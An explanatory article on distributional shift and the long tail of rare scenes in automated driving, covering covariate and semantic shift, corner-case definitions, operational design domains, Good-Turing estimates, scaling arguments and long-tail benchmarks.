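# Distributional shift and the long tail of rare driving scenes

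## What are distributional shift and the long tail in driving?

Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Automated driving is prone to it because the models learn from recordings of past traffic and then run in new traffic. Much of the difficulty comes from the long tail, the very many kinds of driving situation that are rare individually but not in total. Both problems matter most for an automated driving system, the hardware and software that together drive a car without human control, because there may be nobody in the car who can take over when the software gets a scene wrong.

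### One scene, from sensors to brakes

Suppose a motorcyclist has fallen and lies across the lane, with the motorcycle on its side a few metres further on. A car with an automated driving system approaches at 50 km/h, about 14 metres a second.

The car's cameras record images, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, returns a cloud of points. Few of those points come from the rider, because a person lying flat rises little above the road surface. The perception system then turns the sensor data into objects, positions and road layout. A detector draws a box around each region that probably contains an object, and a classifier (often the same network) assigns the box a category. Nearly all the people in ordinary recordings are upright. This low, horizontal shape might score highest as "pedestrian", "motorcycle" or background. If background scores highest, no box appears.

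Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next to work out each object's path and speed. If a box drops out for a few frames, the tracker may have to start again, and the car gets 14 metres closer to the object with every second this takes. Prediction then estimates where each object will go. The estimate depends on the object's category, because pedestrians can turn in any direction, while motorcycles move fast and mostly follow the lane.

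The planner, which sets the car's path and speed, works from this list of objects and forecasts. It can brake for the rider only if the list contains something at the rider's position. Low-level controllers turn the plan into steering and braking. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the same chain into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act.

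Some developers replace most of the chain with an end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns sensor data into a driving path. The model can learn from the paths that human drivers took, without a list of named objects. But it still learns from recordings, and very few of them show a person lying in the road.

### What supervised learning takes for granted

Most perception models come from supervised learning. Human annotators, often with software to help them, go through recorded drives and attach the right answer to each image or lidar scan: a box here, the word "car" there. This yields n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where x is the sensor data and y the label. Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the average error small:

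L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's output for example i, and the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the output gets further from the label. Because L is an average, each kind of scene counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the data. If one example in 100,000 shows a fallen rider, a model can be wrong on all such examples and its average loss will barely increase. Engineers can give rare examples extra weight, but only if the data contains them.

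A second limit is the closed label set, the fixed list of categories that developers write before training. A classifier typically computes one score per category and rescales the scores to sum to one. It therefore labels an object from outside the list as the wrong category or as background, and the score for the wrong category can be high.

The list of object classes a model is trained to detect can be narrower than the range of objects in its recordings. *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception* (Peri, 2026) describes an example in nuScenes, a public collection of labelled driving data. Annotators labelled many kinds of object, but the standard benchmark groups children and police officers with the far more numerous adults as "pedestrian". It omits strollers, debris and a category that includes shopping carts and rubbish bins. A model trained to that benchmark may therefore have no output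 for strollers, even though they appear in the recordings it processes.

The training distribution is the mix of situations, with their frequencies, from which the training data came. Hodge and colleagues note that developers often assume that training data, test data and the data a system receives on the road are all independent draws from the same distribution. If that holds, a low average error on a large held-out test set is good evidence of a low average error in use. The assumption is false to some degree on almost all public roads.

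### Two kinds of shift

Distributional shift means that P(x, y), the probability that input x occurs together with the correct label y, differs between training and use. The difference can be in the inputs, the labels, or the relation between them.

Covariate shift is a change in how known kinds of object or scene look. P(x) changes while P(y | x), the relation between an input and its correct label, stays the same. For example, a cyclist in fog is still a cyclist, but the image has less contrast than the training images. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then runs at night. They also count as covariate shift sensor faults that blur the image, and the import of a car for the American market into the United Kingdom, where vehicles, weather and road layout differ.

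Semantic shift occurs when a model encounters a kind of object or scene that has no category in its training data. If annotators labeled the data before electric scooters reached the streets, the model has no label for them, so P(y) for that label was zero in training and is above zero in use. Unlike in fog, the right answer is not among the model's possible outputs, so better visibility would not help.

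*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, so they can occur together, as when the unlabelled scooter appears at night. The proportions of familiar categories can also change, as when a car moves from a quiet suburb to a city full of bicycles. Hodge and colleagues also describe concept shift, in which the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. A driving example would be a city that bans right turns on red, where a junction looks the same as before but the correct path changes.

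Papers differ on what "distributional shift" means. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives "distributional shift" and "domain shift" as other names for covariate shift, whereas *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) uses "distributional shift" to cover both covariate and semantic shift. The broader sense is more useful here because a car has to cope with both kinds of shift.

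### Familiar things in unfamiliar arrangements

A scene can also be new even though everything in it is familiar. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compares two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. In the other, a construction worker holds a portable sign, and the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any good training set contains many people, poles and stop signs. The two scenes differ in whether the pole is fixed in the ground, and a perception model could label every object correctly without recording that.

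Behaviour is another source of novelty. A cyclist riding against the traffic looks like any other cyclist, and a car reversing up a motorway slip road looks like any other car, so both are easy to classify. Problems can arise in prediction if the model has learned that vehicles travel in the lane's direction. The fallen motorcyclist combines both problems, since a person is a familiar object but lying in a lane is unfamiliar behaviour.

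A longer list of object categories cannot by itself cover the long tail, because scenes also differ in how objects are arranged and how they behave. The number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of elements being combined.

### The long tail and its neighbours

A modest number of common situations make up most driving, such as the car in front slowing down or a pedestrian waiting at a crossing. The long tail is the very large number of other situations that a given car might meet once in its life or never. Koopman argues that each of these events is so unlikely that it is probably missing from the training data, but there are so many of them that their combined risk is too large to ignore. Peri applies the term to object categories, where a few classes such as cars dominate the data and many others hardly appear. The tail of situations is longer than the tail of object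 categories because it also includes unusual arrangements of common objects.

Engineers use several terms loosely for events in the tail. A rare event is one that seldom happens. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, requires an edge case to have a rare but plausible value of a single parameter, such as extreme rain. BSI's *Corner case* (2020) requires a rare combination of two or more parameter values. An older definition of Koopman's, preserved in the workshop notes Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021), also treats a corner case as a combination of normal conditions, such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway, which are each ordinary in a northern winter.

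In those notes, Koopman also defines an edge case as a rare situation that needs specific design attention. His later essay defines it as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it may be in the real world. His examples are people in shorts in winter and, for a fleet that collected its data away from construction zones, high-visibility vests. The later definition is more useful for finding where a learned model might fail. Koopman also holds that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect shows that the system met an edge case. That seems too strong, because a model can fail on a well-represented scene when training went badly, and calling every such mistake an edge case doesn't help explain why it happened.

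An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those in a model's training data. Whether a scene is OOD therefore depends on the particular model and its data, and rarity on the road isn't enough to determine it. For example, a company might film a staged motorcycle accident from twenty angles and add the footage to its training set, which would make that rare scene a familiar input. A common scene can also be OOD if the training data contains nothing like it.

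### Corner cases as a property of the data

Early research on corner cases in perception mostly described them through examples. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes corner cases as data that occur infrequently or represent a critical situation. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) describes them as unexpected and unknown situations and sorts them into levels, from faulty pixels to unfamiliar objects to whole traffic scenarios.

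Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such catalogues reflect what people find difficult and leave out what a given dataset contains. They point out that Bogdoll and colleagues class a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the BMW and Daimler systems allowed to drive themselves under narrow conditions operate only in traffic jams. Their example of the opposite error is a child who runs out from behind a parked car. This is dangerous, but training data may cover it well. It is difficult because the parked car hides the child until late, and the remedy is to drive slowly past parked cars.

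Their own definition starts from the data. Let D be the set of labelled sensor readings in the training data, and P_D the distribution of those readings. A new reading x with label y is a corner case if and only if

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

Schmidt and colleagues then distinguish a covariate corner case, where the whole input is improbable but its label is known, from a semantic corner case, where something unfamiliar occupies part of an otherwise ordinary scene. Their example is Cityscapes, a dataset of street images with no bad weather or aeroplanes. For a model trained on it, a foggy street is a covariate corner case and an aeroplane on the road is a semantic one.

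Under this definition, a corner case stops being one as soon as developers add it to the training data. Two companies with different recordings therefore have different corner cases, and no universal list can exist. The definition makes the term clearer, but almost any exact image has a probability close to zero, so someone must choose a simplified representation of the image and a threshold. The definition also covers only single readings, so it excludes the hidden child, and the paper leaves events that unfold over time to future work. It has no term for danger either, so an oddly coloured plastic bag and a fallen rider could qualify equally.

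The rider example also shows that the line between covariate and semantic shift is partly conventional. A person is a known category, so a person in an unusual posture looks like covariate shift. Schmidt and colleagues, however, count unknown variants of known categories as semantic shift when the rest of the scene is ordinary. The classification also depends on whether annotators were told to label people on the ground as pedestrians.

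### The operational design domain

No manufacturer claims that its system can drive everywhere in all conditions. Each system is designed for a particular set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). Connected Automated Driving's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2025) reproduces the international definition, under which an ODD can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and can require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. For example, a robotaxi's ODD might be the surface streets of one city, at up to 70 km/h, except in snow.

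Regulators now address the ODD too. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. Three months earlier, the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) described a draft of the rules that required manufacturers to specify the ODD's geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting, traffic and other road users.

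The ODD differs from the training distribution because the makers write the ODD to state the conditions the car is meant to drive in, whereas the training distribution depends on what the recording cars happened to pass. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it. But if the training data has only a few images of the rare sign, the model may never learn it, and the sign is then OOD for the model. The way the engineers set up the training can also keep the model from learning a sign that has enough images. Conversely, a street one block beyond the permitted area is outside the ODD even if it looks just like the streets in the training data.

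During a drive, the system has to monitor whether it is still inside its operational design domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) describes this monitoring as essential for deciding when to start a minimal risk manoeuvre, which should bring the car to a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. A map and a clock can show whether the car is on a permitted street at a permitted hour, but they can't detect an unfamiliar scene there, such as the rider in the lane. Detecting that requires a check on the sensor data.

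## Why can no training set list every road situation?

Recording more driving makes fewer scenes unfamiliar. A large enough fleet, filming enough roads, will eventually record a fallen rider. But the number of possible scenes grows faster than any log of them, and the scenes still missing are the ones that take longest to find.

### Combinations outgrow the log

Suppose an engineer describes each scene by one object and its surroundings. She distinguishes 50 kinds of object, 10 poses, 5 degrees of occlusion (how much of the object something else hides), 20 behaviours, 6 kinds of light, 8 kinds of weather and 40 road layouts. Multiplying these gives 96 million possible scenes. Most real scenes contain more than one object, and with two objects the count rises to about 2.4 trillion. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each recording a scene every second for ten hours a day, would need more than 180 years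 to record them all, even if no scene repeated.

Many of these scenes can't happen and many others call for the same response, so the total overstates the problem. A learning system can also succeed despite a huge number of possibilities. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, note that the board game Go has about 10^360 states, yet deep learning has reached superhuman play. They distinguish the curse of dimensionality from the curse of rarity.

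The curse of dimensionality is the growth in the data a learner needs as the number of variables rises. If all we know about a function of d variables is that it changes gradually, mapping it to within an error ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^d measurements. With ε = 0.1, seven variables take 10 million measurements and fourteen take 100 trillion. The curse of rarity is that safety-critical events are so infrequent that most recorded data contain little information about them. Go also has many variables, but its developers can have a program play as many practice games as they want, whereas a fleet of cars can record a motorcyclist falling only when it happens.

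### Estimating what a log has missed

Nobody can count the kinds of situation that a log lacks, but there is a simple way to estimate how often a car will meet one. The missing mass is the probability that the next situation is of a kind absent from the data so far. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

missing mass ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once.

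Suppose a company has logged 1,000,000 driving events, and 400 kinds of event appear only once. If we remove one event from the log, the other 999,999 still include its kind unless that kind appeared only once. This is the case for 400 of the million events, so the estimated missing mass, the chance that the next event is of an unlogged kind, is 400 / 1,000,000 = 0.0004. A fleet that meets 100,000 events a day would therefore meet about 40 a day of kinds the company has never logged.

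The estimate doesn't require a list of the unseen kinds, or even their number, but it assumes that logged and future events are independent draws from the same distribution. Ten video frames of one accident are a single encounter. If the company counts them as ten, that kind of event drops out of N₁ and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate is also a poor guide to a new city, where the mix of events differs. A car may handle many of the 40 unfamiliar events correctly, so they should not all be counted as failures.

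### How slowly the missing mass falls

Let pᵢ be the probability of kind i. The next event is of kind i with probability pᵢ, and n earlier events all missed that kind with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Summing over all kinds gives the expected missing mass:

E[Mₙ] = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

*Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) derives the same formula as the error rate of a very simple learner that stores each labelled example in a table. The learner gives the stored answer when a kind comes up again and fails when a kind is new, so its error rate equals the missing mass.

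How fast this falls depends on how the frequencies are spread. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. A smaller β means a heavier tail, with more of the total probability in rare kinds. The rate then follows in four steps:

1. After n events, the log almost certainly contains the kinds with a probability well above 1/n and lacks most of those well below it.
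2. The boundary lies near the rank k at which k^(−β) ≈ 1/n, so k ≈ n^(1/β).
3. The total probability of all kinds beyond rank k is roughly proportional to k^(1−β).
4. Substituting for k, the missing mass is roughly proportional to n^(−(β−1)/β).

With β = 2, the exponent is 1/2, and a tenfold cut in missing mass takes 100 times as much data. With β = 1.25, the exponent is 1/5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times as much. If the rare kinds in the million-event log followed that curve, getting from 40 unfamiliar events a day to four would take 100 billion logged events, and the next tenfold cut would take 100,000 times as many again.

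A model may need more than one sighting of each kind of situation to learn from it. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) derives the same exponent and finds that requiring several sightings doesn't change it, but only multiplies the amount of data needed by a constant.

The result depends on the shape of the tail. If there were only m kinds, all equally common, Hutter's formula would give a missing mass of about e^(−n/m), which soon becomes negligible as n grows. Real data can be much less even. Hutter counted the first 20,469 words of a book and found that more than half of the different words appeared only once. He did not estimate β for traffic, so anyone who applies the formula to driving has to assume a value for it, and also assume that one power law describes the whole tail.

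### Why a neural network may learn the tail even more slowly

Hutter's learner has a separate table entry for each kind of example, whereas in a neural network, common and rare examples change the same weights. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that this sharing makes the tail harder to learn when the common examples have ambiguous labels.

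There is often more than one right way to act on the road. A driver behind a slow lorry can wait or overtake, but the recording contains only what that driver did. Even if a network has correctly learned that the two choices are equally likely, each recorded choice still produces an error, which changes the network's weights in a random direction.

The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights slightly after each example or small batch. Over T steps, a rare example with probability p comes up about pT times and pushes the weights the same way each time. Its signal therefore grows in proportion to pT. The random pushes from common examples partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The signal-to-noise ratio is about

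pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

The network learns the rare example reliably once this ratio reaches a constant, after a number of steps proportional to 1/(dp²). Hutter's table needs about 1/p examples. If a kind of example is ten times rarer, the table needs ten times as much data and the network needs a hundred times as much. With Zipf frequencies, the network's error falls as T^(−(β−1)/2β), so the exponent is half of Hutter's.

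| β | Data for a tenfold cut in error, lookup table | Data for a tenfold cut in error, network with ambiguous common labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's companion post, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), says that the exponents in published scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and data, are typically below 0.1. It estimates that with an exponent of 0.1, cutting the loss from 10^(−2) to 10^(−6) would take (10⁴)^10 = 10^40 times as many parameters and as much data.

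The figure of 10^40 is very sensitive to the exponent. At 0.2, which is Hutter's value for β = 1.25, the factor is 10^20, and at 0.3 it is about 2 × 10^13. All of these are far out of reach, so the argument against relying on more data alone doesn't depend on the exact figure. But the paper does not measure the exponent on driving data. It uses β = 1.25 as an example, which gives the 0.1 it reports from other fields.

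The proof also rests on an artificial case, in which the network has one hidden layer and nine in ten examples belong to a single common type, whose label is effectively a coin toss. The labels of the rare examples can be chosen at random, so learning one need not help with another. The paper conjectures that deeper networks would do worse, but doesn't prove it.

They also call the slow rate an information-theoretic limit, which is too strong a claim, because a lookup table trained on the same artificial data would need each rare example only once. Hutter also considers noisy labels and finds that they don't change his exponent for Zipf data. The extra slowness therefore comes from how the network trains, and a different training method might avoid it.

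Mobileye, which published both posts, has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It develops driving systems, and the companion post promotes Meteor, its in-house tool for finding rare scenes. Anyone can check the derivation, but the commercial interest is a reason to be careful about using a result from a small artificial network to judge the prospects of end-to-end driving models.

### What a single rare example is worth

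A long-tailed training set contains many kinds of scene that appear only once. The traditional advice is to keep a model from fitting these rare examples too closely, because some of them are errors. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that following this advice makes a model less accurate when the data has a long tail.

He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. For example, photographs of birds include different species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. He assumes that a learner often can't label a subpopulation correctly until it has trained on at least one example from it. Suppose a training set of n examples contains just one from a particular subpopulation. If the subpopulation's true frequency is around 1/n, more examples will probably appear when the model is used, and fitting this one reduces the overall error by an amount on the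 order of 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, fitting the example barely reduces the error.

A learner can't tell from a single example which case applies. If it ignores all single examples, it loses the useful ones, so it has to fit the useless ones as well. Feldman calls a label memorised if the model gets it right after training on that example but probably would not have done so without it. Learning a long tail well requires memorisation in this sense.

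His numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, with the i-th most common kind appearing at a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. By the Good-Turing formula, the estimated chance that the next example is of a kind absent from the data is also 17%, and memorising the training examples doesn't help the learner with those kinds.

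A developer with one recording of a fallen rider should therefore want the model to fit it. Feldman also finds that limits on memorisation, including model compression, can reduce accuracy most for rare subgroups. If a company shrinks a network to run on a car's computer, accuracy on rare scenes could fall while accuracy on common ones hardly changes. The result assumes that the correct label is hard to infer from the other examples. Where a model can infer it, one more example adds less.

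### Rare events give noisy gradients

Even when the data contains rare events, training may make poor use of them. At each step, training software averages over a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight. If one scene in a million is safety-critical and a batch holds 1,000 scenes, only about one batch in 1,000 contains a safety-critical scene.

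Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, compare the usual estimate of the gradient with one that uses the same draws but sets the contribution of every ordinary scene to zero. Under their assumptions, both estimates are right on average. But if safety-critical scenes make up a share p of the data, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 1/p times as large as that of the other. If one scene in a million is safety-critical, it is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they define rarity as r = −log₁₀ p, which makes the factor 10^r, though the factor is inversely proportional to p.

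The theorem assumes that ordinary scenes contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the size of the gradient does not depend on whether a scene is critical. These conditions are hard to satisfy together in a driving model. The paper predicts that the condition on size will hold best early in training, but the model still learns a lot from ordinary scenes at that stage. According to the paper, neither condition has to hold exactly. Its clearest example is a different task, in which a network learns to control the surrounding vehicles to challenge the car under test, and uneventful scenes contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The factor of 1/p is therefore better read as an illustration of how bad the problem can get than as a measurement of how real driving models train.

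Liu and Feng argue in a 2022 preprint that the critical events used for training should include near misses, in which the car avoided a crash, as well as crashes, because the model needs to learn both what worked and what failed. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) reports that research led there improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% with simulation data that combined near misses and failures more effectively.

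According to Liu and Feng, common remedies for unbalanced data, such as giving rare classes more weight, usually handle ratios of common to rare examples below 1,000 to 1. In safety-critical perception, the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. A dangerous error can also require several mistakes in a row, and such a sequence is rarer than any single mistake in it.

As a car gets safer, it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from, which worsens the shortage. Its safety also takes longer to measure. The relative uncertainty of a measured crash rate is about 1/√k after k crashes, so an estimate accurate to about 10% needs around 100 crashes, and a safer car has to drive more miles to reach that number.

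### Fixing surprises one at a time

The shape of the probability distribution matters a great deal for a company that tests its cars and fixes problems as they occur. Liu and Feng argue that the shape is not essential and that what matters is how rare the dangerous events are, which may be right for learning any single kind of event.

Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The first car has 100 possible kinds of surprise, and each occurs once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, the engineers have met each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all.

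The other car can meet 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring on average once in 100 billion miles. After the same billion miles, the engineers have met only about 1% of the kinds. Even if every fix works perfectly, the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million to 1.01 million miles. Halving the rate of surprises would take nearly 70 billion miles of testing.

The two cars start with identical safety records, and each has about 1,000 surprises during the test, but the engineers can tell them apart by counting how many surprises repeat. Nearly all the surprises repeat for the car with 100 kinds of surprise, while about 990 of the other car's 1,000 surprises occur only once. This method applies the Good-Turing estimate to failures, and it gives an early sign of whether fixing them one by one can work.

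Koopman's figures are hypothetical, and in his talk he puts a question mark after the suggestion that real driving has a heavy tail. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he concludes that engineers can help by generalising from recorded surprises to whole classes of unusual situation, but that a car also needs to detect when it has met something new and stay safe. In his later essay, he adds that the world keeps changing and that retraining on a known problem may not fix it. He speculates that bad behaviour is especially hard to correct in end-to-end driving models.

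### The argument's weak point is generalisation

Most of these calculations assume that each kind of situation has to be learned separately. In Hutter's table, an example of a fallen motorcyclist doesn't help with a fallen cyclist, and fixing one of Koopman's surprises leaves the others unchanged. People don't learn to drive that way. A learner driver who has never seen a rider lying in the road will still brake. Liu and Feng note that people typically need less than 100 hours of training, which can't include more than a tiny part of the tail.

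Part of the argument also may not apply to a model that generalises. Hutter accepts that his learner is not a realistic description of deep learning and that models which generalise may follow different curves. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) studies data whose parts combine according to rules. It uses artificial data generated from a grammar, in which each class label expands into a few symbols, each of those expands into more, and so on down to the sequence that the network receives as input.

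Suppose the grammar has 10 labels, 10 symbols at each level, 10 possible expansions for each symbol, and three levels at which each symbol expands into two. It can produce 100 million different sequences. But when all expansions are equally common, the theory predicts that a deep network needs only around 10,000 examples to learn to classify the sequences, because it can learn the rules and reuse them. A large number of combinations is much less of an obstacle if the same parts keep recurring.

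The long tail returns when some of the rules are themselves rare. If the frequencies of the expansions follow a Zipf distribution, the classification error eventually falls with the same exponent as in Hutter's model. The network can handle a new combination of familiar parts, but it still must be trained on each rare part. When the network instead predicts the next symbol in a sequence, the overall exponent depends on the structure of the grammar, and the Zipf distribution affects only the details of the curve.

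Neither task is driving, and it isn't clear which better resembles learning a path from sensor data. Roads also have many exceptions, such as a construction worker's hand-held stop sign, and a model needs another rule for each. Generalisation reduces the number of lessons a model needs, but nobody knows by how much for real traffic.

The number of missing situations also depends on how someone sorts events into kinds. In the million-event log, an engineer who files "fallen rider in rain" and "fallen rider at dusk" separately, instead of putting both under "obstacle in the lane", will find more kinds that appear only once. The estimated missing mass will then be higher, even though the road and the cars are the same.

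No single list of kinds is correct, but some lists are more useful than others. For predicting failures, two scenes belong together if a model that learns to handle one can usually handle the other. Feldman notes that his subpopulations need not match human categories, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data. A model that brakes for anything solid in its path might need only one broad kind where a classifier needs hundreds. Good-Turing is therefore most informative when engineers group events by how the model responds to them. They can test the grouping by leaving a kind out of training and checking whether the model still handles it.

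There is therefore a strong case that no training set can list every road situation, but one may still be good enough, depending on how far models generalise and how much risk remains where they don't. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua themselves think the tail of rare scenes can be enumerated with tools that group scenes by meaning.

### How a low average loss can hide a repeated failure

Training minimises average loss, so a model can fail on every fallen rider and still score well. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the same example and point out that such a failure is reproducible, since it recurs across many variations of the scene.

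Testing might also miss rare situations. If fallen riders appear in one scene in 10 million, a test set of a million randomly chosen scenes has only about a 10% chance of including one.

Another model might miss one object in 10 million at random and have the same average error from such misses, but the effect on the road would be very different. A random miss may last a single frame, and the tracker can often fill in the missing detection. The model that can't recognise fallen riders is likely to miss the same person in frame after frame as the car approaches, so the planner gets no signal to brake.

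Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a car should be safe across the whole range of scenarios, and their proposed training method, scenario boosting, concentrates on the worst type of scene instead of the average. This can't be the only goal, because a rare failure may cause less total harm than a common one, and engineers with limited time have to consider both frequency and severity. The worst case also depends on which scene types someone thought to include.

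Distributional shift is another reason to look for repeated failures. The average failure rate is low only because fallen riders are rare where the company collected its data. If the fleet expands to a city where motorcyclists fall 50 times as often, failures involving fallen riders will also happen 50 times as often, even though the model has not changed.

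## How much worse do perception and planning get on rare or unfamiliar roads?

Rare scenes barely affect an average score, so researchers have to find them and score them separately. The measured drop in performance then depends a good deal on which scenes they choose.

### How rare the tail is in recorded driving

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, for testing end-to-end driving models on long-tail scenes. It contains 4,021 driving segments with images from eight cameras around the car. The paper lists the total length as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments at the stated 20 seconds each would total about 22 hours.

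To find the segments, Waymo first used software to search the logs for situations on a list, such as a detour around roadworks, a cyclist losing control or a large box in the lane. The search relied on labels that other software had already attached to the logs, including detected objects and their tracks. Google's Gemini model helped to search for unusual objects for Spotlight, a category of hand-picked difficult scenes. Human reviewers then removed any scenes that weren't long-tail.

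In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the software kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. The reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving about 2,070 miles, or roughly one in every 3,100 miles logged. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a day would cover more than 300 such miles each day.

The 0.03% figure depends on Waymo's list, which includes some situations that human drivers handle every week, such as turning across heavy traffic. It also depends on the automatic labels, because if the labelling software missed an object, the search could have missed the scene too, and developers would particularly want those scenes.

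*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having annotators inspect every one of 423,798 images from 11 existing driving datasets. They spent more than a minute on each image, or over 7,000 hours in total, and drew about 513,000 boxes around objects and scenes in 90 rare classes, including wheelbarrows, carriages and people on crutches.

Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, or at most about 0.07%, and some appear in fewer than 50. Several images can show the same wheelbarrow, so there may be even fewer separate encounters. Only one of the eleven datasets, a collection made for traffic signs, contains all 90 classes. The nuScenes images contain 56. Those from KITTI, an older German dataset, contain 47, so a detector trained on them alone would have no examples of the other 43.

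### Recognising rare objects and driving in rare conditions

Rare objects can also be hard to see. In the SearchAD group that includes balls, shopping carts and wheelbarrows, the median box measures less than 28 by 28 pixels. Embacher and colleagues tested whether models could find every image of a class from a written description or from five example pictures. Descriptions worked better than pictures, and extra training on SearchAD helped considerably, but they still call the results unsatisfactory. Unlike these search models, a car's detector gets many frames of the same object, which makes its job easier, but it also has to recognise the object in time to brake.

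An overall score is a poor guide to how well a model handles covariate shift, such as night, fog or snow. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained driving models at NVIDIA on up to 8,192 hours of recordings from more than ten countries. About 9% of the data came from night driving and 5% from snow or ice. If a model's error on snow and ice were twice its error elsewhere, its average error would be only 5% higher than if snow and ice made no difference.

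The NVIDIA team tested its models in areas that were absent from the training data but had the same mix of road types, light and weather. The test therefore measures how models perform on new roads in familiar conditions. To learn how a model performs in snow, a developer needs a score from snow alone, and a company planning to enter a new city needs a score from that city.

### Forecasting the hardest few per cent

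The choice of test cases matters a lot when evaluating forecasts of other road users' movements. *SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) selects difficult cases from nuScenes recordings in three ways: by how badly a baseline model forecast them, by how soon a collision would occur at current speeds, and by the type of manoeuvre. Its model makes 25 forecasts for each road user, and only the best one is scored, by the distance between its final position and the road user's actual final position.

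| Difficult cases | Time ahead | Error on difficult cases | Error on ordinary cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% with the largest forecast error | 2 s | 1.58 m | 0.19 m | 8.3 |
| 1% with the highest collision risk | 2 s | 0.40 m | 0.19 m | 2.1 |
| Abrupt lane changes | 2 s | 0.40 m | 0.19 m | 2.1 |
| 1% with the highest collision risk | 6 s | 1.50 m | 0.79 m | 1.9 |
| Abrupt lane changes | 6 s | 1.41 m | 0.78 m | 1.8 |

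An error of 1.58 metres, nearly half the width of a lane, is large for a forecast only two seconds ahead. But the ratio of eight is partly a result of choosing the cases for their large errors. When cases are chosen by danger or type of manoeuvre instead, the error only about doubles. This is probably the fairer estimate of how much worse the forecasts get in unusual traffic, but the larger figure matters too, because a planner must also handle the worst forecasts.

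The riskiest cases are not always the hardest to predict. For predictions two seconds ahead, the error was slightly lower on the riskiest 1% of cases than on the riskiest 2%. Rao and colleagues suggest that the riskiest cases include cars following each other closely, which is hazardous but easy to predict.

On the 1% of cases with the largest errors, the new model's final error was 28.8% lower than the next best model's. This improvement came with a slightly larger error on ordinary cases, where the new model's average error along the path was 0.16 metres, compared with 0.14 for an earlier model.

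### Scoring a plan when several answers are right

The NVIDIA results show a comparable gap in planning. After training on all 8,192 hours, the smaller of two networks predicted the human driver's position three seconds ahead with an average error of 0.88 metres for lane keeping, 1.54 metres for lane changes and 1.73 metres for turns. Lane keeping makes up 91.8% of the data, lane changes 3% and turns 5.2%. Rarity may explain only part of the gap, because a turn would be harder to predict than a straight line even if both were equally common.

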